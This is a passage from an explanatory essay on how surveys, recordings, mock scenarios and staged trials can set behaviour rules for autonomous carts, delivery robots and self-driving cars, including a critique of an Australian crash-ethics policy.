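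The designer of a cart could do better by first ruling out any option that more than one in ten walkers finds unacceptable, then choosing the one passengers like best from the rest. Walkers come first because they bear most of the risk of injury and may have no other route, while passengers chose to ride.

#### When the survey found no difference

With a single walker, the survey found no clear preference for either side, but the cart still has to pass somewhere.

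If the programmer applies the traffic rule only to groups, as the survey suggests, the software needs a definition of a group. A cart approaching one person with two others a few metres behind might change sides halfway. Using the same side for everyone avoids this and makes the cart easier to predict. The penalty for using the other side should be small, so the cart can still go where there is more room, as pedestrians did in Greenwich.

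### Learning from what people do

Researchers can avoid writing the reward by hand by using inverse reinforcement learning, in which software searches for a reward that would explain the recorded movements of people or vehicles. *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that handwritten rewards for social behaviour are often poorly defined or reflect the designer's own choices. In one of its examples, a robot should pause partway to its goal, let a person pass and then continue. Most people would do this without thinking, but it is awkward to write down as points.

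Simple habits are easier for a machine to learn. Golchoubian and colleagues cite a robotic wheelchair by Johnson and Kuipers that learned to keep right by observing pedestrians. The same method would work in a country where people keep left, without a new survey.

But recordings show what people put up with as well as what they approve of. In Greenwich, 95% of people who met a pod head-on moved aside. Software trained on such encounters could learn to keep going, because people nearly always move. If it met 300 people a day, about 15 wouldn't move, perhaps because they were looking at a phone or couldn't move quickly. The survey's passengers gave the opposite rule as a reason for staying behind a walker, saying the cart shouldn't rely on people getting out of the way.

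Learning from recordings of human-driven carts has a similar problem, since the software would copy the drivers' bad habits along with their good ones. If some drivers are patient and others pushy, a single reward function fitted to all of them may not match how any of them drives.

Stated norms fail in a different way, by leaving some cases uncovered. A cart that always follows the group ahead will stop when the group stops to read a departure board, and the survey doesn't cover how long the cart must wait before moving on. Real crowds also produce situations that weren't in the survey's sketches.

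It makes sense to use recordings to predict what people will do and stated norms to decide how the cart may respond. Even if the software predicts a 95% chance that a walker will step aside, the norms could require the cart to slow down early enough to stop if she doesn't. This delays the cart by a second or two if she does step aside.

### Using answers to write public rules

City councils and regulators can use surveys too. In *An Exploration of Mock Scenarios as a Prospective Method*, Robinson, Grimm and colleagues (2024) tested whether a concrete story changes how people judge a draft law. At a 2023 conference on robot law and policy, 41 attendees read an invented city ordinance for autonomous vehicles. The ordinance limited the vehicles' weight, speed and width, required the operator's contact details, banned recording or uploading video "to the cloud", and prohibited stopping near accessible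 entrances.

Eleven people read only the ordinance. Another 14 also read about a company, MoonBot, that was filming the streets to make a map for its delivery robots. The remaining 16 read about a scooter that collided with a delivery robot. The scooter's owner called the number on the robot and reached a menu for ordering food.

The stories made no significant difference to how people rated the ordinance's likely effects on safety, privacy or the number of robots. But with groups this small, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 1.1 standard deviations, or more than one point on the five-point scale.

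People did suggest different changes:

| Suggested change concerned | Ordinance only | MoonBot | Scooter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size, weight and other vehicle features | 8 of 11 | 2 of 13 | 8 of 13 |
| Uploading data | 4 of 11 | 7 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Contact details | 2 of 11 | 5 of 13 | 5 of 13 |
| Emergency stop | 3 of 11 | 1 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

These differences are plausible, but the evidence for them is weak. The largest, between 8 of 11 and 2 of 13, has a *p*-value of about 0.01, but it is one of 21 possible comparisons across the study's seven themes and wouldn't be significant after a Bonferroni correction.

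The answers about whether MoonBot broke the ordinance are also puzzling. The ordinance required robots to be less than two feet wide, but MoonBot's were exactly two feet wide, and the company uploaded video. Robinson and colleagues report that nobody answered yes, three answered maybe and 11 answered no. Yet they also write that many participants cited the uploads as a clear violation. Perhaps someone reversed the answers when recording them.

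Even so, a council could use the method before a public consultation. After reading about the scooter, some residents would probably ask for a phone number that reaches a person. The council should use several stories, though, because one vivid accident could dominate the responses.

#### An Australian survey about crashes

Rafiee (2025), in *Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, turns survey answers into a proposed policy for programming cars. Australian adults read about the legal position in six unavoidable crashes and judged each one. They could choose to have the car pick at random among the justifiable outcomes.

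Random choice was the most popular answer in five of the six crashes. In the other, most participants preferred to injure a motorcyclist in full protective gear rather than kill either the passenger or a motorcyclist without a helmet. Rafiee then looked at what people preferred in some of the other crashes with the random option removed, and drew up four principles:

1. Choose injury over death.
2. If every option is fatal, confine the harm to those who caused the danger, and spare people who obeyed the law.
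3. If everyone is equally at fault, avoid actively killing anyone.
4. If these principles don't settle the matter, choose at random.

Rafiee applies the policy to all six crashes, and it never chooses at random, even though that was participants' favourite answer in five of them. The policy allows random choice only as a last resort. There is a case for this, since some people may have picked the random option to avoid choosing a victim, and their second choices are then informative. But the policy also gives up the advantages Rafiee claims for random choice, such as making it harder for people to exploit a car's predictable behaviour.

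The legal information may have shaped the answers as well. In the crash where the car's brakes fail, for example, the car can't legally save its passenger by hitting a bystander. If participants had just read that, they may have preferred to spare the bystander partly because of it. Rafiee left out the detailed statistics for lack of space, so a regulator can't tell whether the winning answers had only a narrow lead.

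#### Should the majority decide?

Rafiee argues that engineers and ethicists shouldn't settle such questions alone, and that people may refuse to buy or accept cars that violate their moral expectations. Fairness is another reason to consult the public, who will bear the risks. Ordinary people may also notice things that experts miss, such as how unpleasant it is to have a cart behind them.

A majority can want something unjust. Rafiee left out choices between old and young people because they were discriminatory, so even this survey didn't let the public decide everything. People also change their minds when they get more information. A popular rule can also have bad effects that respondents didn't consider. For example, if cars always hit the motorcyclist most likely to survive, they would hit riders who wear helmets instead of riders who don't.

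In a terminal, most people might prefer a cart to keep close to the wall, which some blind people follow with a cane. Even a large majority wouldn't make that acceptable. Regulators should first rule out options that are illegal, discriminatory or dangerous to a minority, and then use surveys to choose among the rest. They should also ask people in the minority what they object to, since a small change to the rule may resolve the objection.

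### A sequence for a new machine

Suppose a railway station wants an autonomous luggage carrier, and the designers need to decide what it should do behind a slow group of people. They could run four studies, each more realistic and expensive than the one before. The thresholds below are judgement calls, which the designers should set before they see any results.

The designers start with a sketch survey of about 500 people, each randomly assigned the role of walker or luggage owner. Several drawings show the luggage carrier following, signalling or asking people to move, and everyone answers the same questions. The designers drop any behaviour that more than a third of either group finds unacceptable. If walkers and owners disagree about a remaining behaviour, it goes on to the next stage. If many people suggest a behaviour that wasn't on the list, such as hanging back until the walkers spread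 out, the designers add it.

The next step is videos and simulation. In *Overlapping Social Navigation Principles*, Ikeda, Higger and colleagues programmed a robot to pass someone in different ways and had people rank videos of it online. The robot's behaviours combined social norms, perceived safety and legibility, meaning how easily people can tell what the robot will do next. The researchers propose that the strength of each principle depends on the others, so the designers should film combinations, such as following at two distances with and without a light. If the video ranking differs from the sketch survey's, the designers should generally trust the videos on speed and timing.

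The simulation shows the drawbacks of each rule. If following leaves the carrier stuck for over a minute on more than one trip in 20, the rule needs an exception, such as letting the carrier give a quiet signal after 20 seconds.

The third study is a supervised trial in a closed-off part of the station, with an operator who can stop the carrier. TRL warns in its report on the Greenwich trial that it takes effort to properly consider vulnerable road users' views, so the 40 or so volunteers should include wheelchair users, blind people and people who walk slowly. The designers use the button test to set the following distance, and ask volunteers what they thought each signal meant. If even two of the 40 think a signal means "go ahead" when it means "wait", the designers should replace it, because the same error rate would produce 50 misunderstandings in 1,000 encounters. Even if the trial reveals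 no problems, some may remain, since a problem that affects 3% of people has about a 30% chance of not appearing among 40.

If the operator has to step in to prevent a collision, the carrier shouldn't go into the open station until the designers have found and fixed the cause.

Finally, the designers observe the carrier in ordinary use and briefly interview people who have just met it. They need counts from before it arrives, and should repeat the observations during the first year, because TRL also advises later trials to consider how familiarity changes behaviour. Different results call for different changes:

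- If people step aside but say the carrier should have waited, it should slow down earlier and stay further back.
- If wheelchair users start avoiding its corridor, the station should move or suspend the route while someone finds out why.
- If people learn to step in front of it because it always stops, the designers should give it a quieter route or lower its speed. They shouldn't make it less willing to stop.
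- If it keeps meeting a situation that nobody drew, such as a school party sitting on its suitcases, they should sketch that situation and start again with a short survey.
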